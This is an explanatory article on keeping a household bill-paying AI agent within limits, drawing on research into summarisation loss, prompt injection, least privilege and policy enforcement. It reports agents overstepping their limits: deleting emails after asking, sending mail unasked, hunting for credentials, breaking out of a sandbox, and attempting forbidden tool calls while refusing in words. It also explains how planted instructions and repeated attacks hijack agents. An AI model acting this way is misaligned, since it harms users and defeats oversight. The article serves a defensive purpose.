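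Users can slightly improve the odds that an instruction survives summarisation. With one summariser, putting "This is an important constraint" in front of an instruction raised its survival rate from 24% to 38%. Instructions given late in a session generally survived better than early ones, but people tend to state their conditions at the start.

A change to the harness works much better. Wang and colleagues had a small second model read each user message and keep a separate list of standing instructions, which the harness attached to every summary. The list preserved more than 90% of the instructions. In a two-choice quiz, where guessing would score 50%, models then chose the action that respected the instruction 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%. But a quiz is easier than a live inbox, and the 13 sessions with deletions after a reminder suggest that keeping the instruction in the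 model's context is only part of the solution.

OpenClaw has something similar, a memory file that survives compaction, but the agent wrote Yue's rule into it only after the damage was done. Larger context windows also delay the problem. Some leading models can now take in a million tokens, or about 2,900 emails of the average length in the experiment. A single search for unpaid invoices might never fill that window, but an agent that watches the household's bills all year, reading web pages as well as mail, very likely would.

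### Refusing in words and acting anyway

In one of the 13 sessions, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step, so anyone reading only its text would have thought it was waiting for an answer. It went on to delete eight emails.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often a model's actions contradict its words in this way. They gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including finance, medicine and law, and asked for things the field's rules forbid, such as patient records. Five of the seven requests in each field used tricks meant to get round a model's training, and two asked outright. They ran each request under three versions of the standing instructions. One was neutral, one added a paragraph telling the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and one urged it to use its tools freely. With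 repeats and some harmless requests for comparison, this gave 17,420 results. Software recorded whether the model attempted a forbidden call and whether its final message refused the request.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model attempted no forbidden call:

| Model | Neutral | Safety paragraph | Urged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
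| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

Even with the safety paragraph, models refused in words but attempted the forbidden call anyway in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. All six models did this. The worst case was GPT-5.2 under the instructions that urged tool use. It refused in words in 266 runs and attempted the call in 211 of them.

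Claude's lead is smaller than it looks, because in 74% of its neutral runs it called no tools and so could not call a forbidden one. In runs with at least one tool call, the models each avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Doing nothing is a reasonable response to someone trying to get patient records, but a household that wants its bills paid needs an agent that can act within its limits.

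The 219 cases may have a milder explanation. The software scored the model's last message, after all the tool calls, so a model might have fetched the records, seen what they were and declined to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira doubt this for the 167 runs with a single forbidden call, since the model called once and stopped. But a model that looked at the records and then decided not to share them would also make one call and refuse. A late refusal still does some good when the model has fetched records, but not when it has cancelled the home insurance, because refusing afterwards doesn't reinstate the policy.

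We can infer little about the household from these rates, because the household isn't trying to trick its own agent and the models tested are older than those behind the agents now on sale. But a developer still can't learn how a model will act by testing what it will say.

In some of the failures, the model recognised the objection and went ahead anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira sorted the written reasoning by keyword, a crude method, and put 222 of Claude's 254 failures in this class. In another run, not included in that count, Claude identified the request as an attempt to manipulate it, but decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and tried to read four passwords and keys. It had predicted what people would object to, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted, but had not given the objection enough weight.

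Cartagena and Teixeira suspect that training is the cause, because the people who rate models have mostly rated text. If refusing and choosing a tool depend on partly separate processes inside the model, training it to refuse would have less effect on which tools it chooses. They present this as a hypothesis, and nobody can confirm it from behaviour alone. If they are right, having raters judge what the agent did as well as what it wrote should help.

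### What developers do about it

Anthropic has published a constitution and OpenAI a Model Spec, both long documents on how their models should behave. Like implied terms in a contract, these documents can supply some of the limits a user leaves unstated. For example, they can forbid a model to deceive a supplier even if the household never mentioned deception. Developers use these documents in training, so the rules in them are instructed limits too.

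The 2026 tests compare finished models, so they can't separate the effect of a written statement from that of everything else in training. They do show that models differ greatly in how often they keep to a stated limit. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models security tasks that they could finish only by breaking a plainly stated limit. The least compliant model kept to the limit in 34% of runs, and the most compliant did so in 87%.

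Developers also train models to rank the sources of their instructions. The company's standing instructions come first, then the user's messages, then anything the agent reads in an email or on a web page. Ranking that last group lowest matters most for prompt injection. Cartagena and Teixeira's safety paragraph gives some idea of how much a standing instruction can do when the user pushes the other way. It raised the share of runs without a forbidden call by 15 percentage points for Claude and 42 for GPT-5.2, with the other models in between, but GPT-5.2 still attempted a forbidden call in 27% of runs. Standing instructions can also do harm, since the paragraph urging tool use made five of the six models worse. Ranking helps only when two instructions conflict, and the household's agent had no instruction to leave the deductible alone.

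Developers can train the agent to ask when no instruction covers a case. Economists reached a similar conclusion about contracts. When a contract doesn't cover a situation, someone must have the right to decide, and it should be the party whose decisions affect the result most. For the family's insurance, that party is surely the family.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that agents overstep less when they ask before continuing, although it tested agents that write software. It gave four agents 500 harmless tasks that offered chances to overstep. In one task, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder, and three of the four deleted a file that held the only copy of some important passwords. OpenHands, the one agent that asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. The other three act fairly freely and overstepped in 5.4%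 to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent and the model it used.

Much of that difference comes from the product rather than the model's training. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. Training also matters, since swapping the model within one product changed the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points. A company that wants its agent to ask before acting would do well to build the question into the harness. It should not judge the agent by how many questions it asks, because, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, a strategic system could ask when it expects agreement and go ahead without asking when it expects a refusal.

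Qu and colleagues also found that it helps to state what the user has authorised. They wrote two versions of each task, identical except that one included a short section stating what the user consented to. Claude Code overstepped in none of the paired tasks with that section and in 17.1% of them without it. The researchers treat this as a pitfall in designing such a test, because an agent that is told the limits no longer has to work them out for itself. A household can use the same effect to its advantage by spelling out the limits.

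The household would do better to list what the agent may do than what it may not. "Read our bills, compare prices and draft messages, and ask before you do anything else" is shorter than the list of prohibitions and covers the deductible, the lodger and the credit card without mentioning them. It has gaps too, but the agent asks the household about anything not listed. The household will be interrupted more often, and will save less money while it is too busy to answer. The instruction also belongs in the agent's permanent settings or memory file, because anything the household says only in the chat can be lost when the chat is summarized.

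## Deciding which accounts and powers to give it

An agent can't misuse an account it can't reach, or send a bad email if it can't send email at all, so the household can limit it through access as well as instructions. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, that a program should get only the access its task needs. This limits the damage from any accident or error without anyone having to predict what will go wrong.

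They also recommended fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system refuses anything nobody has expressly permitted. This follows the same principle as telling the agent what it may do instead of what it may not, but here software enforces the rule.

Least privilege, the rule that a program should get only the access it needs, is easy to apply to payroll software because its owner knows which files it uses. It is harder to apply to an agent told to "get my monthly bills down", because nobody knows what access the task requires until the agent has looked into it. Tight limits also make an agent much less useful. Without access to a calendar or a credit card, a personal agent is "little more than a glorified chatbot", according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*. Users seem willing to grant this access. The founder of Instinct, a startup that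 makes a personal agent, says almost 40% of its users link a credit card within three weeks, Inc. Russia reports.

### The smallest grant for the job

The household can still go through the job piece by piece and ask what each piece needs:

| Part of the job | Smallest access that does it | What the household gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Find the bills | Read a mailbox that receives only bills | Bills that go elsewhere |
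| See what leaves the bank account | Read the account | Nothing |
| Compare prices | A browser with no saved passwords | Prices that only customers can see |
| Ask for a discount | Save a draft for a person to send | Speed |
| Pay the bills | None, if the bank already pays them automatically | Nothing |

The job as worded barely needs the payment tool. A new supplier might require a deposit and the old one might charge an exit fee, but the household could pay those itself.

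Whether an agent can write or only read matters most where a mistake would reach other people. According to the AI Incident Database, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported in August 2026 that the agent Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking with her. The email was innocuous, but she disconnected her mailbox. If she had given the agent read-only access, it could not have sent the email from her account.

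Narrow tools help even without extra rules. Hong and colleagues tested this with a medical-records assistant running on GPT-5. When it had two general tools, one that could request anything from the records system and one that could submit anything to it, the assistant broke a checkable rule in 39% of 300 tasks. When the researchers replaced these with eight tools, each for one kind of request, the figure fell to 23%. The narrower tools may have made the assistant less able to finish its work, since it completed 59% of its tasks with them and 64% with the general ones.

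### Passwords, tokens and the banks

An agent needs a credential to get into an account, and the simplest is the owner's password. With it, the agent can do everything the owner can do. The company that runs the account can't easily tell the agent from the owner, and the owner can shut the agent out only by changing the password everywhere it is used.

Giving the agent a token instead of a password avoids most of these problems. The owner signs in on the account provider's website and approves a list of permissions, such as reading transactions. The provider then issues the agent a token, a long string of characters that works only for those permissions. The owner can cancel the token at any time without changing the password.

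Cancelling an agent's access token doesn't delete the data the agent has already copied. The AI Incident Database describes a user named Vo who withdrew Instinct's access to a Google account. The agent then acted on email data it had kept, though nobody has confirmed that it could still get into the mailbox. A household that disconnects an agent should also ask the company to delete any data the agent kept.

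Shared passwords caused much of a dispute between American banks and agent makers in October 2026. Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, that large banks had found outside agents operating in their customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Some banks had also seen agents phoning call centres or doing things that no customer appeared to have asked for.

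According to Mills's sources, Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that Charles Schwab's chief executive had said the company was blocking unauthorised agents. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October that letting in just any outside agent was too risky for the bank and its clients.

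The evidence that agents acted on their own is thin. It comes from unnamed people at or close to the banks and doesn't include the number of accounts involved or the amount of money lost. Morgan Stanley said it had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms. Mills herself told CBS News that the agents were mostly following their users' instructions and were not emptying accounts.

David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, replied that most of these cases were customers sharing their credentials with agents such as Muse and Instinct. That might break a bank's terms, he said, but the cases were "in no way cyberattacks". He thought banks should support agents their customers had authorised, and that worried banks could limit the agents to read-only access. He called full write access with the customer's own credentials a different category of risk that should be approached carefully.

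Sacks is right that an agent the customer has let in is not an attacker, but a bank often can't tell the two apart. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to work out whether a customer had authorised an agent or whether it had got in some other way. When both use the customer's password, they look the same. Tokens would solve much of this problem, because the bank would know which agent was calling and what the customer had agreed to. A Chase spokesperson said the bank supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, companies that connect banks to other services. Most banks had already allowed read-only access or were moving towards it.

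Read-only access to the bank account is a good choice for a household because the agent can find forgotten subscriptions and rising insurance premiums but can't move any money.

### What a spending cap limits

If the household wants the agent to pay bills, it can cap the agent's daily payments. With a cap of c dollars a day and n days between checks of the account, the household can lose at most c × n dollars through the payment tool. With a $100 cap and a weekly check, that is $700, compared with the $4,000 in the account.

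If a $100 daily cap resets at midnight and the household checks every Sunday at noon, the agent can spend up to $800 between checks, because that time includes parts of eight calendar days. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period instead limits the total to $700.

A protocol from Stripe and the internet company Cloudflare lets agents open accounts and put software online, with a default spending limit of $100 a month, according to the newsletter There's An AI For That. That limit would be too low for some household payments. Meta says the average order placed through Muse is over $200, according to Inc. Russia, and even a $100 daily cap would stop the household's agent from paying an ordinary winter electricity bill.

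Limiting the agent to named payees works better for regular bills. Suppose the household pays five companies about $550 a month in total and gives each one a monthly ceiling slightly above its usual bill, for a combined limit of $610. The agent can then pay out at most $610 a month, even if nobody checks. With only the daily cap, an unchecked agent could pay out $3,100 in a 31-day month, to anyone. Overpaying a company the household already uses is also much less serious than paying a stranger, since the company will usually take the extra off the next bill. The drawback is that the agent can't pay a new supplier, which may be cheaper, until someone adds it to the list.

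A cap on the payment tool doesn't limit payments made through the bank's website. The household could instead open a second account with no overdraft, put $700 in it and give the agent access to that account only. The agent then can't take more than $700 out of it by any route.

### The mailbox as a way into other accounts

Even the second account doesn't limit the household's total loss, because the agent also has access to the mailbox. Many companies treat control of a mailbox as proof of identity, so the agent could reset passwords on other websites as well as the insurer's. Some companies also email a one-time code to anyone who logs in from an unfamiliar device, and the agent could read that too.

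Suppose the bank emails its login codes and password resets. The household also has $9,000 in savings there, and a shopping account with a saved card that has $5,000 of unused credit. With the current account included, the agent could then reach $18,000, nearly 26 times the $700 that the cap allowed.

This is a worst case, because many banks send codes by text message or through an app, and most agents will never look for a way into other accounts. But an agent can start looking without bad intentions. Anthropic's coding agent began searching for other credentials after an ordinary login error, and a bill-cutting agent locked out of the electricity company's website might request a new password just to finish its job.

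An agent with read-only access to a mailbox can still get into other accounts if their password-reset links or login codes are sent there, because all it has to do in the mailbox is read the message. Read-only access is much safer for a bank account, where looking at a balance moves no money.

The household can deal with this in three ways. It can set up a second mailbox for the agent and have suppliers send their bills there, while password resets still go to the old one. This is the most reliable option, but the household has to change its contact details with each supplier, and a supplier that sends bills to the new address may start sending password resets there too. The household can also move login codes from email to an app or a physical key that the agent can't use, though this protects only accounts that still ask for the code after a password reset. Or the harness can hide any email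 that contains a code or a reset link. This takes the least work, but the filter has to recognise every company's wording, and a single missed email may let the agent into an account.

### Which rules software can enforce

Caps and payee lists are simple rules, and the household will want others. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules can be enforced by what he called an execution monitor. This is a program that checks each step another program is about to take and can halt that program, but has no information about later steps.

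Write σ for a complete run of the agent, meaning everything it does from start to finish, and P for the set of runs that a rule allows. A monitor can enforce the rule only if every forbidden run has a point of no return:

if σ is not in P, then σ has a finite opening part τ such that no run that begins with τ is in P.

The rule "No payment above $50" meets this condition because the first payment above $50 would irreversibly break it, and the monitor can refuse that payment. "No more than $100 in any 24 hours" also meets it, because the monitor can keep a running total.

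A monitor can't enforce "Pay every bill eventually", because the agent could always pay an overdue bill tomorrow, so it is never certain that the rule has been broken. "Act in my interest" is also unenforceable, because the monitor has to allow or block an action before the outcome is known. For example, paying a $90 exit fee is sensible if the agent then finds a contract that saves $300, but foolish if it never switches supplier. The monitor would also need a definition of the household's interest precise enough to compute.

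Schneider's monitor must also be able to evaluate each run by itself, so it can't enforce some rules about secrets. For example, whether an email to the insurer reveals the household's income can depend on what the agent would have written if the income had been different, but the monitor can check only the email the agent actually wrote. It can enforce a cruder rule, such as blocking all email to the insurer once the agent has opened a bank statement.

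A rule that meets the condition is still hard to enforce if the monitor can't determine what an action does, for example when the agent pays by clicking on a web page.

### Turning a rulebook into checks

Hong and colleagues measured how much of a realistic rulebook can be enforced by software. They took the written rules for an airline's customer-service agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical-records assistant, and discarded sentences that only gave information or had nothing to do with the agent's behaviour, which left 126 rules. Software could enforce 93 of them (74%): 42 of the airline agent's 51, 17 of the car assistant's 18 and 34 of the medical-records assistant's 57.

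Most of the checks were simple. Only 5 of the 93 enforceable rules needed the more elaborate methods that researchers often study, which track the order of events or the movement of information. Hong and colleagues used six kinds of check, which would look something like this for the household:

| Kind of check | A rule for the household's agent |
|---|---|
| Check the values in a call | Refuse a payment to anyone not on the list |
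| Check the form of the output | Reject anything that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the user |
| Check the order of events | Block payments until the agent has opened the bill |
| Track information | Keep bank statements out of emails to suppliers |
| Ask the user through fixed software | Show the payee and amount before a first payment |
| Use fixed wording | Report each payment in a standard form that the model can't edit |

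The rules that software couldn't enforce were mostly about manner, truthfulness, the order of a conversation and common sense. One barred the airline's agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it, so someone has to decide what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder version that code can check, such as blocking compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". This would stop improper offers, but also frustrate a passenger who writes "I want my money back". The household would face the same choice with "don't agree to a worse contract". It could forbid contracts longer than twelve months, but would then miss a good one that lasts eighteen.

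Hong and colleagues found no sign that strict rules make an agent less useful. With the checks in place, the car assistant completed 72% of its tasks, up from 59%, and the medical assistant with eight tools completed 67%, up from 59%. The airline's agent also did slightly better, though that could be chance. The agents probably improved because a refusal comes with an explanation, so they can try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result. The checks reject any call that breaks a rule they cover, so they necessarily stopped every violation of those rules.

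These results are encouraging for a company with a single-purpose agent. They apply less to the household, because all three agents had a known job and a short list of tools. The medical rules may also not resemble what a hospital would ask for, because a language model wrote them.

### Writing a new policy for each request

Tiffany and colleagues built Sapien for agents whose job changes with every request. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the request and the tool descriptions, and writes a policy that sets out which sequences of tool calls the request justifies. The model reads no emails or web pages at this stage, so strangers can't influence the policy. Ordinary software then checks every call against the policy, and when it refuses one, it gives the agent the reason.

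The policy can depend on what the agent learns during the task. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", it requires the agent to read the list of invoices before paying, and allows a payment only to Acme and only for the amount on the invoice. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, Sapien leaves part of the policy blank and fills it in after the agent has fetched the list. Sapien can also use a language model for checks that code can't make, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

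Tiffany and colleagues tested security by assuming that an attacker completely controlled the agent, then checking whether the policy still allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a set of 97 mostly short tasks in office work, travel and banking, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, compared with 83% to 87% for a plain list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and more than 600 tools, Sapien ruled out 65% of 212 attacks and the plain list 32%. Real attacks would succeed less often than these figures suggest, because a real model resists some of them.

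Sapien only slightly reduced the number of tasks agents completed. They finished one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than they did with no policy. Four models each tried 20 of the longer tasks once, and together they finished 43 of 80 with Sapien and 45 without. Some failures occurred because the policy writer had guessed at unseen data. In one, the policy required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". Users also waited longer, as an AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds on average with Sapien, compared with 12 to 62 without.

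Toolathlon was harder to protect because the attacks there misused tools that the task itself needed. In one, the agent had to compile interview feedback, and the attacker wanted it to change a rejection to a strong recommendation to hire. More than four-fifths of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out, on both sets of tasks, similarly depended on the meaning of some text. For the household, Sapien could make sure that an email goes only to the broadband company, but it couldn't reliably stop the agent from accepting a worse contract in that email.

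Hong and colleagues are sceptical of having a model write a policy for each task, which they argue brings back the unreliability that strict rules were supposed to remove. Tiffany and colleagues reply that writing one policy from a trusted request is much easier than carrying out a long job among untrusted emails. In their own results on Toolathlon, 16% of successful attacks got through because the policy was looser than it needed to be, so the policy writer does make mistakes. Far more got through because no exact rule existed.

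Because a vague request produces a loose policy, the household can help by asking for less at a time. "List our subscriptions and what each one costs" requires no power to act, and "pay this month's water bill" requires only permission to make one payment to one company. The household would also have to restrict the browser, because Sapien works best with narrow tools. For the longer tasks, Tiffany and colleagues removed a tool that could run any Python code.

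### How far isolation helps

Timothy Lee takes a more relaxed view in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, around mid-2025). He thinks organisations can control agents with the methods they already use to manage people who might make mistakes or pursue their own interests. A new employee, for example, gets a key to one office and a login for some of the files. Lee argues that this principle of least privilege is even easier to apply to agents, because an employee does many jobs in a week, while a company can start a fresh copy of an agent for each job and give it only what that job requires.

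Lee's main example is the coding agent. Claude Code could work only on files in one folder of his computer, so it couldn't damage the system or read his email. Other coding agents work on a copy of the code in a sandbox, an isolated machine in the cloud. The user deletes the copy and starts again if the result is bad, and a programmer reviews good results before anyone uses the code.

This works because writing code and using it are separate steps. The household's agent doesn't have that separation. Running it on an isolated machine protects the family's laptop, but its emails to the insurer still have to leave that machine, and deleting the agent afterwards doesn't bring them back. The household also can't copy one of the safeguards Lee relied on, which was that the agent couldn't see his email, because a bill-cutting agent needs email access before anything else.

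A reader of Lee's article raised a different objection, that a sandbox can't contain an agent capable of breaking out of it. This is no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment in July 2026. But it is a smaller worry for a household that already lets its agent act outside the sandbox.

The household could still use part of Lee's method. One copy of the agent could read the bills, without a browser or the ability to send email, and another could compare prices, without access to the mailbox. A person would carry the list of current prices from one to the other. Neither copy could reset a password, because that takes both the browser and the mailbox. The household would lose some convenience, and the agent could no longer negotiate by itself.

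Margaret Mitchell and three co-authors, then all at Hugging Face, took a much stricter position in their 2025 paper *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argued that the risks to people grow as people hand over more control. They ranked systems by how much control the model has, from programs in which its output doesn't affect what happens next to agents that write and run their own code beyond preset limits. They opposed building the last kind and favoured systems in which people keep some control.

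Lee also wants people to keep control, and he expects that they will. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others had warned that competition might push organisations into giving up human checks, but Lee thought this implausible in high-stakes industries such as finance, where a bad decision can cost people their careers. The banks' decision in October to restrict agents, even though they knew their customers wanted them, supports his view. The customers' behaviour does not, because many had given an agent their bank password against the bank's rules, and nobody in a household has the job of checking such decisions.

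The household's agent is not fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense if it can use only the tools it was given. Muse comes closer because it can build its own connections to outside services. This distinction suggests a test that doesn't require a household to settle the larger argument. The household can ask whether the agent could use its current access to get more. A read-only bank connection passes this test, but a browser combined with a mailbox that receives password resets fails, because the agent could use them to get into other accounts.

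## Keeping text written by strangers from steering it

Anyone who knows the household's email address can put text in front of its agent, and so can anyone who runs a website the agent visits. If one of them gets the agent to follow an instruction in that text, they can use the agent's access without having a password or token of their own. This is prompt injection, which NIST, the US standards agency, also calls agent hijacking.

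### Instructions and data in one stream

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases. A visitor to a website could once type a database command into the box for a name, and the database might run it. Programmers now send their own commands separately from the visitor's text, so the database never treats that text as a command.

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the household's request, the water bill and a stranger's email as one sequence of text, with no separate channel for data. The harness marks where each part came from, but the marks are part of the same sequence. Developers train the model to give more weight to its user's words, but nothing forces it to do so every time.

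Some harnesses put separators around outside text or repeat the user's request after it. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) uses both methods for comparison. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that methods like these still rely on what the model has learned, so they can't guarantee anything.

The agent also can't ignore every instruction in the mail. A water bill that says "Please pay $41 by 14 December" is an instruction from a stranger, and the household wants the agent to act on it. A planted request for a bank statement may be just as polite and grammatical. The household has agreed to pay for its water but not to send anyone its statements, and the agent can't establish that from either email.

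### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes this weakness in an ordinary program. In about 1977, a company called Tymshare sold time on shared computers and offered customers a compiler, a program that turns written code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in the folder where it kept usage statistics, and Tymshare kept its billing records in the same folder. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging notes, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

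A deputy acts with someone else's authority. The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and Hardy explains that it had no way to specify which of the two it was using. The household's agent has the same problem when it reads an invoice it can pay. It would use the household's authority to send money to an account chosen by whoever wrote the invoice. If the invoice is fake, the agent uses that authority to pay a thief.

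The agent is also easier to misuse than the compiler, because Tymshare's customer could choose only a file name, while someone who plants an instruction can request any action the agent is able to take.

Tymshare tried adding rules about which files a program could open, but each rule either created a new hole or broke a legitimate program. Hardy preferred what he called a capability, a token that identifies one file and permits its holder to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler a token for the debugging file, and had none for the billing records. The household's list of approved payees can work the same way. If the payment tool offers "water company" as a choice and has no field for an account number, a fake water bill can't redirect the money.

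### The dangerous combination

An agent is most at risk when it has private data, reads text from strangers and can send data or spend money. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case on GitHub in which planted instructions caused an agent to read files from a private project and publish them in a public one. Reading and publishing are both ordinary actions for a coding agent, but doing one after the other exposed the private files.

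The household's mailbox alone supplies the whole combination, because it holds bank statements, receives email from strangers and can send email. The browser adds more text from strangers and another way to send data out, since the agent can use it to type data into a form on any website.

Strangers can't use an agent to steal data if it has no access to private data, doesn't read text from strangers, or can't pass on what it reads by sending, browsing or publishing. Stealing money is simpler because a thief doesn't need any private information to receive a payment. An agent that can't see a household's bank statements might still pay a fake invoice.

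Doshi and colleagues propose labeling every tool to show whether its output is private and whether it can write to the outside world. Software outside the model could then block private data from reaching a tool that writes to the outside world. They worked out the proposal for an agent that only manages a calendar. In the household, banning the agent from sending private data would keep bank statements from a thief, but would also stop it from showing a new energy supplier last year's usage.

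### What training has achieved

Developers train models on examples of planted instructions and reward them for carrying on with the user's task. The results improved a great deal in 2026. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives figures for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July with a safety report called a system card. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

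In a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the web, a true attack success rate of about 2% could still have produced this result.

OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to instructions planted in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). This score can't be compared with Anthropic's figures because the companies use different tests. VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for their spring 2026 models. Anthropic showed how the success rate of attacks rose with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, and Google published no injection results.

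Gray Swan has since started publishing its own results for many companies' models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. They beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Nemotron is an open model, which anyone can download and run, so a household that sets up its own open-source agent should check which model it uses.

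How well a model resists such attacks also depends on the job it is doing. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts to steer it in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, VentureBeat reports, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The household's agent works more like the model operating a computer, since insurers' websites are made for people with a screen and a mouse.

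Training on more attacks doesn't always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers attacked a small model with two automated tools, then retrained one copy of it on each tool's successful attacks. One tool supplied 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282. In the hardest test, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger set and in 11 against the copy trained on the smaller one. The researchers think much of the larger set repeated the same few tricks in different words.

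They then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trained the model to check whether each action served the user's request. Ready-made attacks now succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 tasks, which the researchers chose because they were known weak spots.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

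Sending an email costs almost nothing, so a stranger can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 will therefore probably fail at least once against someone who tries a hundred times.

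Real attempts are not independent, and published results show how far off the formula is. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for that late-2025 model at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares them with the figures for the two later models, though the tests may have differed.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Success if independent | Measured success |
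|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower, probably because some situations resist nearly every attack while others give way quickly, so further attempts at the resistant ones add little. Still, 63% is far too high for anything connected to a bank account. (It matches the result for p = 0.01 only by coincidence.)

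If the formula held, a household's agent running on Opus 5 and facing one strong attack a week would have about a 10% chance of being hijacked at least once in a year. Most households will face far fewer strong attacks, but a criminal can target many households at once. An email that reaches a million agents and works on 0.2% of them hijacks 2,000. Since many of those agents run on the same model, most emails would tend to work on almost none of them, and an occasional one would work on a great many.

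Gray Swan ran a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack an AI agent without its user noticing. They succeeded at least once against each of the 13 leading models tested (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

### Filtering what comes in

A filter is a separate program, usually a small model, that reads each email or web page before the agent does and scores how likely the text is to contain a planted instruction. If the score is too high, the harness discards the text or removes the suspicious part.

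Discarding text that contains an attack can also remove information the agent needs. In one test, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the retrained model did, but the agent using it finished its user's task only 16.19% of the time, Help Net Security reports. If someone plants an instruction in a water bill, a filter that discards the whole bill protects the user's money but also keeps the agent from paying the bill. Filters that remove only the instruction avoid this problem, as long as they can tell which sentences to cut.

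Filters can add a lot of protection to a trained model. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an attacker with 100 attempts in each situation. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with its improved ones.

Filters, too, can only estimate whether text is an attack, and an attacker can rewrite the text to get past them. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Nasr and others in which attackers who adapted to each defence beat most of the defences tested more than 90% of the time. A filter's score against a fixed list of old attacks may therefore greatly overstate how well it would stop an attacker who adapts.

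### Writing the plan before reading the mail

Another approach is to design the agent so that planted instructions can't determine its actions even when they get past the model, as some will. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a design that splits the agent's work between two models and builds on an idea from the programmer Simon Willison.

Suppose the household asks its agent to pay this month's water bill if it is under $60. A planning model receives only that request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the water company's latest emailed bill, gets the amount due, and pays it if it is under $60. A reading model, which has no tools, then extracts the amount from the email. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks which values came from outside.

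An instruction planted in the bill reaches only the model that reads the bill. It might get that model to return $59 instead of $41, so the household still needs rules about amounts and recipients, which CaMeL can also enforce. But the instruction can't make the agent email a bank statement, because the program has no step that sends email.

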